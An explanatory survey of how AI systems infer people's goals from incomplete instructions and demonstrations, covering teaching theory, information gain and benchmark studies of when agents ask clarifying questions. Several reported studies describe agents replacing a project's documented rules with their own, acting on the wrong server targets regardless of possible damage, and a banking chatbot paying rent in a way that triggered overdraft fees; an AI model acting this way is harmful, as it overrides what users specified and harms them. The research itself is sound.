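Instead of labelling tickets, the employee could write down her rule: "Mark a ticket urgent if the customer cannot use the service." This sentence rules out the keyword rule, which would take about 149 labelled tickets to eliminate. But it doesn't specify whether a customer whose pages take a minute to load can use the service. An employee who counts slow service as urgent and one who doesn't could both write this sentence, so the likelihood ratio between their two rules is about 1. An instruction is therefore evidence about a goal, just as a demonstration is, and a reading remains plausible if someone who meant it might have used those words.

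The phrase "cannot use the service" is ambiguous because people apply it differently. Other instructions lack a detail, such as a request to recolour a spreadsheet's header row that doesn't name the colour. Users also have preferences that they don't think to state. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) describes a user who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to charge a credit card at the end of the month. The chatbot pays at once from the user's current account, which triggers overdraft fees. Unstated preferences are the hardest gap to notice because the request looks complete.

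### Removing information from long tasks

The spreadsheet example comes from a study of agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks by using tools. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, started with complete instructions and had a language model mark the pieces that they could remove. Each piece concerned the goal (what to produce), a constraint (such as a threshold), an input (such as which file to use) or the context (such as who "the team" is). The model also rated how much damage a wrong value would do and how easily an agent could guess the right one, using only the scores 0, 0.5 and 1. The priority for removal was

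$$\text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability}).$$

For example, the name of a required output file has priority 1, because a wrong name fails the task and nobody could guess the right one. An input file that the agent might find by listing a folder has priority 0.5.

These ratings are only predictions, so Pu and colleagues ran agents several times on each shortened task. If every attempt failed, they classed the missing piece as outcome-critical. If at least one succeeded, they classed it as benign when all attempts ended the same way and as divergent when the results differed. They also discarded cases in which the shortened instruction was a clear request for something else. For instance, cutting "find all users between 18 and 34" to "find all users" changes the task without making it unclear.

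The result was 285 shortened tasks from three benchmarks. One of these, MCP-Atlas, tests agents on outside tools and data services. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google solved 87% to 100% of its original tasks in at least one of three attempts, but only 39% to 47% of the shortened ones. When the models could question a simulated user who knew the missing information, they solved 65% to 78%.

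Pu and colleagues deliberately made half of these 100 tasks outcome-critical, so the figures don't measure how often everyday instructions lead to failure. They are more useful for comparing types of missing information. Without the user's help, the models solved 31% to 37% of the tasks that lacked a constraint and 75% to 92% of those that lacked context, though only about a dozen tasks lacked context. Models can often infer the background to a request from general knowledge, but not the threshold a particular user has in mind.

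Gemini 3 Flash did worse when a detail was vague than when it was missing. On about 230 shortened office tasks, it succeeded 29.6% of the time when Pu and colleagues deleted a detail and 19.2% when they replaced it with a vague phrase, such as "a specific shade of blue". They suggest that vague phrases lead agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while a deletion may alert them that something is missing.

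### How often agents ask

The table gives the share of attempts in which an agent asked the simulated user at least one question. Pu and colleagues did not report results for Claude Opus 4.5 on the coding tasks.

| Model | Tool use (MCP-Atlas) | Office work (TheAgentCompany) | Coding (SWE-Bench Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
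| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

On the coding tasks, asking the user questions raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and stayed at 79%. But Sonnet also had less need to ask, since it succeeded 45% of the time on the outcome-critical coding tasks without a user, while GPT-5.2 never succeeded. Whether a detail is missing therefore depends partly on what the agent can work out from the existing code.

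More questions don't always bring more benefit. On MCP-Atlas, being able to ask questions raised the success rates of GPT-5.2 and Sonnet by 32 percentage points each, but GPT-5.2 asked at least twice as many questions. Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Sonnet about the user. It asked 266 questions when told that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when told that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. With the executive, it still got about two thirds of the improvement in its partial-credit score.

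### Requirements that the user does not know

The simulated user in these experiments always had the missing information, but real users may not. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose payments keep timing out. The user asks an agent to "add a retry module to pay again". The shop's logs show that a payment that times out has usually gone through and only the reply was lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The user hasn't seen this in the logs, so they don't know to mention it.

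Instructions for software work often leave out requirements. In 100 real conversations with coding agents, Liu and colleagues found that 56% of the first instructions omitted something the project turned out to need. Of the useful requirements that users added later, the agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) reports an average of 4.53 implicit but critical requirements per task across 163 real software tasks.

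Liu and colleagues then built 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the code, the records or trial runs. The first instruction covered at most two of the five, and none in 39% of tasks. The eight strongest models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, met all five requirements in 61% to 83% of tasks when the instruction stated them, and in 3% to 28% when the instruction was incomplete.

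After each failed submission, the simulated user reported a consequence, such as a customer being charged twice. Even after four submissions, success rates were 23% to 63%. The agents often fixed the reported incident but not the rule that caused it, like a learner that corrects one disputed ticket but keeps the keyword rule.

In most of these failures, the goal was identifiable from the available evidence. In 21 of 100 failed attempts examined, the agent ran a test that showed the problem but never fixed it. In another 25, it replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence instead of a complete specification raised the share of requirements they met at the first submission by 16 to 34 percentage points, but they still did much worse than with the full instruction.

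A wrong guess is more serious when an agent can delete files or stop servers. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on 69 families of server-administration tasks. It varied how clearly the instruction stated the action and its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. Agents acted on the wrong thing mainly because the target was unclear, and signs of greater potential damage had little effect on their behaviour. An agent that weighed its possible regret would have been more careful when a mistake could do more damage.

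### What developers leave out of prompts

A developer who builds an application on a language model writes one prompt for many users and may not be there to answer questions. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) compiled 20 plausible requirements for each of three applications: a travel adviser, a product description writer and a tool that explains code. In the main experiment, each prompt stated ten of the requirements, and the researchers checked whether the model's outputs also met the other ten.

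The researchers counted a guess as successful if the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, which happened in 41.1% of cases. (The keyword rule, which labels 98% of tickets correctly, would just pass this test.) The models guessed 70.7% of the requirements about format, but only 22.9% of those that apply under certain conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather. A developer who looks at a few outputs can easily miss a conditional requirement, because it doesn't affect most outputs.

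Developers also seem to be poor judges of what they need to say. The models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from real prompts even when the prompt omitted them. But a different model may not guess the same requirements. Switching to a newer version reduced performance by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write text that readers could skim.

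Stating every requirement in the prompt has a drawback too, because models miss more of them when there are many. The models met 98.7% of requirements when each prompt stated only one. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and the smaller Llama 3.3-70B met 79.7%. Newer models may handle long lists better, but they still can't follow a requirement that the developer never thought of.

### A speaker who leaves out too much

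People fill gaps in what they hear by assuming the speaker left out only what the context supplies. If someone says "stack three blue blocks, then stack two blocks to the left", most listeners will make the second stack blue too. Linguists call this pragmatic inference. It goes beyond the literal meaning of the words, so listeners should rely on it less when it often leads them to misunderstand a particular speaker.

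*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make this adjustment. The model plays a game in which it builds structures from the instructions of two simulated speakers, Pia and Lisa. Each speaker gives 20 instructions, 12 of which omit a colour or a number. The missing value matches the previous structure in all 12 of Pia's cases but in only four of Lisa's. The model sees the intended structure after every attempt, so it can learn how the speakers differ.

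With Pia, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the natural reading in 88.8% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 92.4% and GPT-5.1 in 98%. With Lisa, Claude still chose it in 92.4% of cases, while GPT-5.1 fell to 79% and Gemini to 70%. The models could not ask questions in this experiment, so sticking to the natural reading was defensible. It was right a third of the time, and another guess might have been worse. But they should have been less confident with Lisa. On a four-point scale, GPT-5.1's confidence in its answers to incomplete instructions was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini's 0.28 points lower and Claude's only 0.1.

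In a second experiment, the models could ask one question per instruction. They gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one and paid 5 for a question. A model that asks and then builds correctly therefore earns 5 points. One that guesses correctly with probability $p$ earns, on average,

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10.$$

Asking is better when $p$ is below 0.75. When an instruction is incomplete, $p$ is 1 with Pia and about 1/3 with Lisa, so a model that has learned the difference should never ask Pia and should ask Lisa all 12 times.

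| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |

None of the models came close to this policy. GPT-5.1 almost never asked, although its confidence ratings had shown that it could tell the speakers apart. Gemini asked about nearly every incomplete instruction, whoever gave it. A model that makes no other mistakes earns 80 points on the 24 incomplete instructions if it always guesses, 120 if it always asks, and 180 if it asks only Lisa.

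Human participants in an earlier study with the same instructions adapted to the speaker more than any of the models did when asking questions, though they were also far from the ideal policy. Half of the participants, 40 people, typed at least one question. They asked questions about 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's. These rates aren't directly comparable with the models' because the participants received no answers and faced no penalty.

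### Hidden goals in planning tasks

Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether models can find a user's unstated goals, using 500 planning problems about tasks such as stacking blocks. Each problem gave the model some of the user's goals and the plan the user expected a robot to follow. The plan was based on false beliefs about the starting situation, so the robot could not simply carry it out. The model had to name all the user's goals.

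The plan is like a single demonstration. Any fact that would be true at the end of it might be a goal, so if there are ten such facts beyond the stated goals, there are up to $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible sets of goals.

None of the four models asked a question unprompted, but the prompt was a direct request for the goals, which did little to encourage questions. Pu and colleagues' agents asked much more often, but they were stronger models and had a tool for asking questions. Qwen3.5-27B named exactly the right goals in 12% to 52% of problems, depending on the problem type, and Gemma-4-26B did so in 4% to 31%.

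Sikes and Sreedharan then told three of the models to ask questions, which another language model that fully knew the goals answered. Gemma's success rate on block-stacking problems rose from 13% to 42%, but Qwen's success rate on problems about rovers fell from 52% to 37%. Some of the answers were wrong or confusing. The models also became more likely to add goals that the user didn't have, with Qwen doing so in 36% of its responses, up from 11%. All the models were fairly small and open-weight, so stronger ones may make better use of the answers.

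### Right on average and wrong for one user

In the block-building game, the natural reading is right for 16 of the 24 incomplete instructions across both speakers. This average describes neither speaker, because the natural reading is always right for Pia and usually wrong for Lisa.

The same can happen with the chatbot that pays the rent. Suppose 90% of customers want it to pay immediately from their current account, and 10% want it to charge a credit card at the end of the month. If the chatbot has to treat everyone alike and both errors are equally bad, it should pay immediately. A test on randomly chosen customers would give this default a score of 90%, however many customers it included, but the chatbot would be wrong every month for the same 10%.

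The customers' preferences form a mixture, and each customer's past payments are a group. Suppose customers who prefer the card have used it for 90% of earlier bills, and the others for 10%. If a customer paid the last two bills by card, the probability that they prefer it rises from 10% to 90%. A chatbot that can't see past payments, or ignores them, will keep following the majority's preference.

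For a new customer, the chatbot can compare the cost of a mistake with the cost of a question. If a wrong guess leads to a 35-euro overdraft fee, a 10% chance of being wrong costs 3.50 euros on average. Most people would probably prefer to answer one short question. If the worst outcome were a receipt in the wrong format, the default would be good enough. (Which question to ask is a separate problem.)

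### OpenAI's policy on intent

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The policy treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, so they are strong evidence of the goal but not the goal itself. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Such memories could correct the default for the customer who prefers to pay by card.

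*OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully meet the new Model Spec and is exploring new ways to train them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, because several considerations already settle their answers. Such examples are like tickets on which the intended rule and the keyword rule agree.

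## Which demonstrations or questions separate the alternatives fastest?

Ruling out the keyword rule for urgent tickets takes about 149 random tickets, but an employee who knows both rules can do it with one, by labelling "Thanks for fixing yesterday's outage" as ordinary. A learner with both rules among its candidates can also find such a ticket and ask her to label it. It has to search about 149 unlabelled tickets for a 95% chance of finding one, but she only has to label that one.

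With more candidates, a teacher needs fewer examples than a learner that asks questions. Zhu (2012) compares the two on threshold rules in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*. Suppose each ticket gives a page's loading time in whole seconds, from 1 to 60, and the employee marks a ticket urgent if the time is at or above her threshold. If her threshold is 20, a teacher can identify it with two tickets, one at 19 seconds and one at 20. A learner that asks questions can halve the range of possible thresholds each time, so it needs at most six. If the tickets are random and all loading times are equally common, the learner needs about 220 for a 95% chance of seeing both 19 and 20. In general, the learner's error after $n$ examples shrinks like $1/n$ if they are random and like $1/2^n$ if it chooses them, while two examples from a teacher are enough at any precision.

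### The teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measure how hard a class of rules is to teach. A teaching sequence for a rule $c$ is a set of labelled examples that fits $c$ and no other rule in the class $C$. If $T(c)$ contains all such sequences, the teaching dimension is

$$\mathrm{TD}(C) = \max_{c \in C}\; \min_{\tau \in T(c)} |\tau|,$$

the length of the shortest teaching sequence for the rule that is hardest to teach.

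Suppose each ticket records four yes-or-no facts, and every candidate rule requires some of them to be "yes". There are 16 such rules, including the one that requires nothing. The employee's rule requires that the customer can't open any page and has a paid account. Three tickets teach it:

| Can't open any page | Paid account | Office hours | First contact | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | no | urgent |
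| no | yes | no | no | ordinary |
| yes | no | no | no | ordinary |

The first ticket shows that office hours and first contact are not required. Each of the other two differs from it in one fact, which shows that the fact is required. If the tickets recorded 20 facts, there would be more than a million candidate rules, but three tickets would still be enough. A rule with $r$ requirements takes $r+1$ examples, unless it requires all $n$ facts, in which case it takes $n$. The teaching dimension of the 16 rules, which is the most examples any of them needs, is therefore 4.

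The teaching dimension is also the minimum number of questions a learner needs in the worst case. If a learner could always identify the hardest rule with fewer questions, those questions and their answers would form a shorter teaching sequence for that rule, which is impossible.

Goldman and Kearns show that finding the shortest teaching sequence is the same problem as set cover. Each example eliminates a set of rivals, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together eliminate them all. No known fast algorithm always finds the minimum, but repeatedly choosing the example that eliminates the most remaining rivals comes within a logarithmic factor of it.

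### Misjudging what the learner considers possible

A teacher chooses examples to eliminate particular rival rules, so the teacher has to know which rules the learner considers. The thank-you note about the outage eliminates the keyword rule but not the rule "contains down". The message "Every page I open gives me an error", labelled urgent, eliminates both but fits "contains down, outage or error". A teacher who is mistaken about which rules the learner considers may therefore stop while a wrong rule still fits.

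Adding one rule to a class can make it far harder to teach. Suppose there are 100 kinds of ticket, and each candidate rule marks every kind urgent except one. The teacher can teach any of these rules by showing one ticket of its non-urgent kind. If the learner also considers the rule "every ticket is urgent", the teaching dimension rises from 1 to 100, because teaching that rule takes 100 tickets, each of which eliminates only one rival.

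Goldman and Kearns also study rules that combine several alternatives, such as "can't open any page and has a paid account, or has lost data". Their teaching sequences work only if the learner knows the maximum number of alternatives. Examples can force the learner to add an alternative, but they can't limit how many it adds. Without a known maximum, the learner could add one that applies only to tickets it hasn't seen.

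### Teaching a reward

For tasks with many steps, Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the fewest demonstrations that teach a learner to behave optimally. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with weights $w$. If the teacher takes action $a$ in state $s$, the learner can infer for every other action $b$ that

$$w \cdot \left(\mu^{(s,a)} - \mu^{(s,b)}\right) \ge 0,$$

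where $\mu^{(s,a)}$ is the discounted total of each feature that the teacher can expect after taking $a$ in $s$. All these inequalities together describe the rewards that make the teacher's policy optimal. Many of them are redundant. Brown and Niekum's algorithm discards the redundant ones and then repeatedly picks the demonstration that supplies the most inequalities still missing, as in set cover.

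The table compares it with an older method that picks demonstrations to shrink the volume of the region of possible rewards. The older method estimates this volume from random samples. The results are averages over 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features.

| Method | State-action pairs shown | Wrong actions by the learner | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.15 | 31.4% | 9 minutes |
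| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.45 | 18.6% | 2.9 hours |
| Set cover | 17.16 | 0.7% | 1 second |

The older method stops too early when two actions are equally good and the teacher demonstrates both. The remaining rewards then lie on a flat slice of the reward space. Because the slice has no volume, the method treats the problem as solved, even though infinitely many rewards still fit the demonstrations.

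Brown and Niekum also built a learner that assumes demonstrations are chosen to teach. It gives less weight to a reward if someone teaching that reward would have chosen more informative demonstrations. When their algorithm supplied the demonstrations for a simulated ball-sorting task, this learner needed fewer of them than a standard Bayesian learner. It could infer the wrong reward from a demonstrator who was just doing the task, because it would treat that person's choices as teaching.

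### Choosing the environment

These demonstrations teach a policy for one environment, so they still don't distinguish an employee who likes the bus from one who likes the north office. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies a learner that can choose the environments in which it observes the demonstrator.

Suppose the employee cares only about where she works, and the learner knows that she likes the north office best and the south office least. It sets their values at 1 and 0 and wants to find the value she places on a third office, in the east. If she can always get to the north office, she goes there every day and reveals nothing more. The company could instead offer her a choice for one day between a car to the east office and a lottery that sends her north with probability $p$ and south otherwise. She takes the car if the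 east office is worth more than $p$ to her. If the learner sets $p$ to the middle of the remaining range each time, seven choices narrow that value to a range smaller than 0.01. For ten offices with a known best and worst, 56 choices are enough, seven for each of the other eight. This assumes that she always chooses what she prefers.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that most earlier work inferred rewards from a single fixed environment. It adds that interaction between a person and a learner doesn't remove the ambiguity if it takes place in only one environment.

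### How much a question can reveal

A learner without a teacher needs a way to rank its possible questions. Its uncertainty about the goal $g$ is the entropy, measured in bits:

$$H(g) = -\sum_g P(g)\,\log_2 P(g).$$

Four equally plausible goals have an entropy of 2 bits. The expected information gain of a question $x$ is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer $y$:

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = H(g) - \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, H(g \mid x, y).$$

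Information gain is easier to calculate when the answers contain no errors. The joint entropy of goal and answer is the entropy of the answer plus the average entropy of the goal once the answer is known. It also equals $H(g)$, because each goal fixes the answer. Subtracting the average entropy of the goal once the answer is known from both expressions gives $\mathrm{IG}(x) = H(y \mid x)$, so the best question is the one whose answer is hardest to predict.

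Suppose the learner considers four rules for urgent tickets equally plausible:

- A: the customer cannot use the service.
- B: the customer cannot use the service and has a paid account.
- C: the ticket contains "down" or "outage".
- D: the customer cannot use the service or finds it slow.

| Ticket to ask about | Rules that make it urgent | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| "Your site is down", paid account | A, B, C, D | 0 bits |
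| "Every page I open gives me an error", free account | A, D | 1 bit |
| "Thanks for fixing yesterday's outage", paid account | C | 0.81 bits |
| "Pages take a minute to load", paid account | D | 0.81 bits |

The learner should ask about the error page first. If the answer is "urgent", asking about the slow pages will separate A from D. If it is "ordinary", asking about the thank-you note will separate B from C. This order never takes more than two questions, whereas starting with the thank-you note takes 2.25 on average.

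The ranking depends on the prior. If the learner initially assigns probability 1/2 to C, 1/4 to A and 1/8 each to B and D, the thank-you note yields 1 bit and the error page 0.95. Wrong answers reduce the gain. If the employee gets 10% of labels wrong, a question that splits the goals evenly yields only 0.53 bits.

### Letting a language model propose the candidates

This calculation needs a list of candidates. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, get one from a language model. The task is to reconstruct a hidden Python function from examples of its inputs and outputs, and the learner chooses which inputs to try. Their method works as follows:

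1. The language model writes 64 programs that are meant to fit the first examples.
2. The method runs them on 64 possible inputs and groups programs that give the same outputs. Each group gets a weight based on how probable the model finds its programs.
3. It tries the input with the highest expected information gain and discards every program that gives the wrong output. If too few remain, the model writes more.
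4. It stops when one group has more than half of the total weight and returns a program from that group.

If the right group starts with weight $p$, no greater than 1/2, and every answer yields at least $\gamma$ bits, an exact version of this method needs at most

$$\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log_2 \frac{1}{2p} \right\rfloor + 1$$

questions. For $p = 0.001$ and one bit per answer, that is nine. The limit does not depend on how rarely the nearest rival disagrees with the target, provided that the possible inputs include a case where they do. However, the method returns a wrong program if a group with more initial weight than the right one fits every answer.

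Chan and Cotterell tested the method on CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 functions, against agents that used the same language models and chose inputs by their own judgment. The table gives the results when both started with one example.

| Model | Examples used, agent | Examples used, new method | Accuracy, agent | Accuracy, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.4% | 16.6% |
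| Llama3.1-8B | 16.6 | 12.9 | 12.9% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5 | 9.0 | 14.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.1 | 10.8 | 25.0% | 33.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | 13.3 | 5.9 | 6.4% | 24.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 16.2 | 13.5 | 23.9% | 17.0% |

The largest saving was 10.5 examples, with Qwen2.5-7B. The largest gain in accuracy was 22 percentage points, with Olmo3-7B when both methods started with ten examples. Ministral-8B became less accurate.

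The choice of questions explains little of this improvement. Picking inputs at random within the same method changed accuracy by at most 6 percentage points and required about one extra example. The main limit was the list of candidates. Depending on the model, 13% to 49% of runs ended because no program the model had written fitted the examples, and 34% to 63% settled on a wrong program. The models tended to put too much weight on the candidate they ranked highest, so the method often stopped too soon. All six models are small or a few years old, and stronger ones should write better candidates.

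Choosing questions well matters more when the competing rules agree on most cases. If the intended rule and the keyword rule are equally plausible, asking about a random ticket yields 0.02 bits of information on average, while asking about a ticket on which the two rules disagree yields a full bit.

### Testing a guess

Many models choose a test by forming one guess and trying cases that fit it, rather than keeping a list of candidates. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Only 6 of 29 people were right the first time they announced a rule. Those six had proposed 1.79 triples that broke their current guess for every triple that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

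In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models a similar task. One starting triple was (−9, 55, −71), which fits several possible rules, including "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". On each of up to 45 turns, the model guessed the hidden rule and tested a new triple. Testing (−15, 21, −3) would not help choose among these four rules because it fits them all. Testing (1, 55, 7) would yield a full bit because it fits only the first two, so either result would rule out two rules. But the models had to think of candidate rules themselves.

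The models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games, and every model proposed more triples that fitted its guess than triples that didn't. Models that more often proposed triples that didn't fit tended to succeed more often. Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. The first instructed the model to take a property of its last triple and test the opposite. The second had it look for both the hidden rule and its complement at once. For models that reasoned before answering, average success rose from 42% to 55% with the first prompt and 57% with the second. For models that answered directly, it rose from 19% to 25% with the first and fell to 13% with the second.

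Training can replace the prompt. After Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tests it had proposed under the first prompt, the model found more rules without being told to think in opposites. It also got better at working out which objects switch on a machine and at correcting its own mathematics. It solved 60% of problems from the 2025 AIME competition within five retries, up from 33%. A larger model's gains in mathematics were too small to distinguish from chance.

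A test that fits the current guess can still be useful, as Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987, because it can refute a guess that is broader than the true rule. For example, a learner that believes the keyword rule expects the thank-you note to be urgent. Asking about that note fits the learner's guess, but the answer eliminates the rule. Reasoning also made the Qwen3 models more successful while making them less likely to test triples that didn't fit their guesses. Expected information gain depends only on how much the candidates disagree, so it doesn't matter whether a test fits the current guess.

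### Combining instructions with demonstrations

An instruction can rule out many candidates that demonstrations would take a long time to separate. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) studied a robot arm that carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The robot might have to seek, avoid or ignore each of five features, such as the distance to the laptop, which gives 242 possible preferences. If the instruction reveals that only the distance to the laptop matters, two preferences remain, and a demonstration shows whether the person wants the mug near the laptop or away from it.

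Hwang and colleagues have a language model read the instruction and mark which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. During training, they alter the other numbers and penalise the learned reward if it changes. This works better than deleting the numbers the language model leaves unmarked, because it sometimes marks the wrong ones. An earlier method that used the instruction only as an input to the reward model needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations.

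Demonstrations can also clarify instructions. If someone says only "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstrated path with the shortest one and infers what the person was avoiding. Its clarified instructions included the correct one 76.4% of the time. On a real robot, with clear instructions, the method reduced average regret by 44.8% compared with the earlier method, and by 59.4% when the researchers supplied the correct marks.

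People's instructions often omit rules they reliably follow. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025) showed 35 people eight arrangements of coloured objects in a box that all followed 12 rules. The participants made eight arrangements with the same patterns, described the patterns in ordinary language, and then wrote them in a formal language they had just learned. An algorithm inferred rules from the participants' arrangements by keeping those that held in every arrangement and would rarely hold by chance.

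| Source | Share of participants whose response included a given rule |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 74–100% |
| Ordinary language | 3–94% |
| Formal language | 0–86% |

For three of the rules, only 3% of people mentioned the rule in ordinary language, but the algorithm recovered it from between 74% and 88% of people's arrangements. Participants also tended to agree that a new arrangement based on their demonstrations matched their patterns, and to disagree that one based on their formal rules did. The comparison is somewhat biased toward demonstrations, because the algorithm searched only for the kinds of rule the researchers had used and the participants were beginners in the formal language. The figures also don't count extra rules that the algorithm may have inferred by mistake.

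### When a question is worth its cost

A question with a high information gain can still be a waste of the employee's time. Let $L(a,g)$ be the regret from following rule $a$ when the goal is $g$. The value of a question $x$ is the expected regret it averts:

$$V(x) = \min_a \mathbb{E}\big[L(a,g)\big] - \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, \min_a \mathbb{E}\big[L(a,g) \mid x, y\big].$$

The learner should ask if $V(x)$ exceeds the cost of asking.

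Suppose the next 1,000 tickets include 12 error reports without a keyword and 8 thank-you notes that mention an outage. The learner assigns a 95% probability to the error reports being ordinary and a 50% probability to the thank-you notes being ordinary. As before, a missed urgent ticket costs 2,000 euros and a false alarm costs 10 euros, so without further answers the learner should mark both kinds urgent. The expected cost of false alarms is then 114 euros for the error reports and 40 euros for the thank-you notes. A reliable answer about the thank-you notes provides 1 bit of information and saves an average of 40 euros. An answer about the error reports provides only 0.29 bits but saves an average of 114 euros. If each question costs 50 euros of somebody's time, only the one about the error reports is worth asking. But if the same rule will label 10,000 tickets, both questions are worth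 asking.

Brown and Niekum's experiments also favour questions chosen by potential loss. On 100 random grids, they compared several ways for a learner to choose the state in which to request a demonstration. Choosing the state where the best action was most uncertain ended up no better than choosing at random, while choosing the one where the learner's current policy might lose the most came close to the sequence a teacher would have picked.

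Language-model agents often fail to ask questions unless prompted, but they can learn some of what they need to know without asking anyone. In *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues, 2026), a robot was sent to find "the barrel with the hazardous content" in a place it had never seen. It had to work out what might count as a hazard, remove tarpaulins and read the signs underneath. Over 15 tasks, its success rate was within 7 percentage points of an ideal policy's and more than four times that of a planner that could not revise its plan.

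Ravichandran and colleagues give the robot a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, discounted by $\gamma$ for each action it takes first. As with the paid questions in the block-building game, this sets a confidence level above which the robot should stop looking. If one more inspection would reveal the correct answer and $\gamma$ is 0.95, that level is 97.5%.
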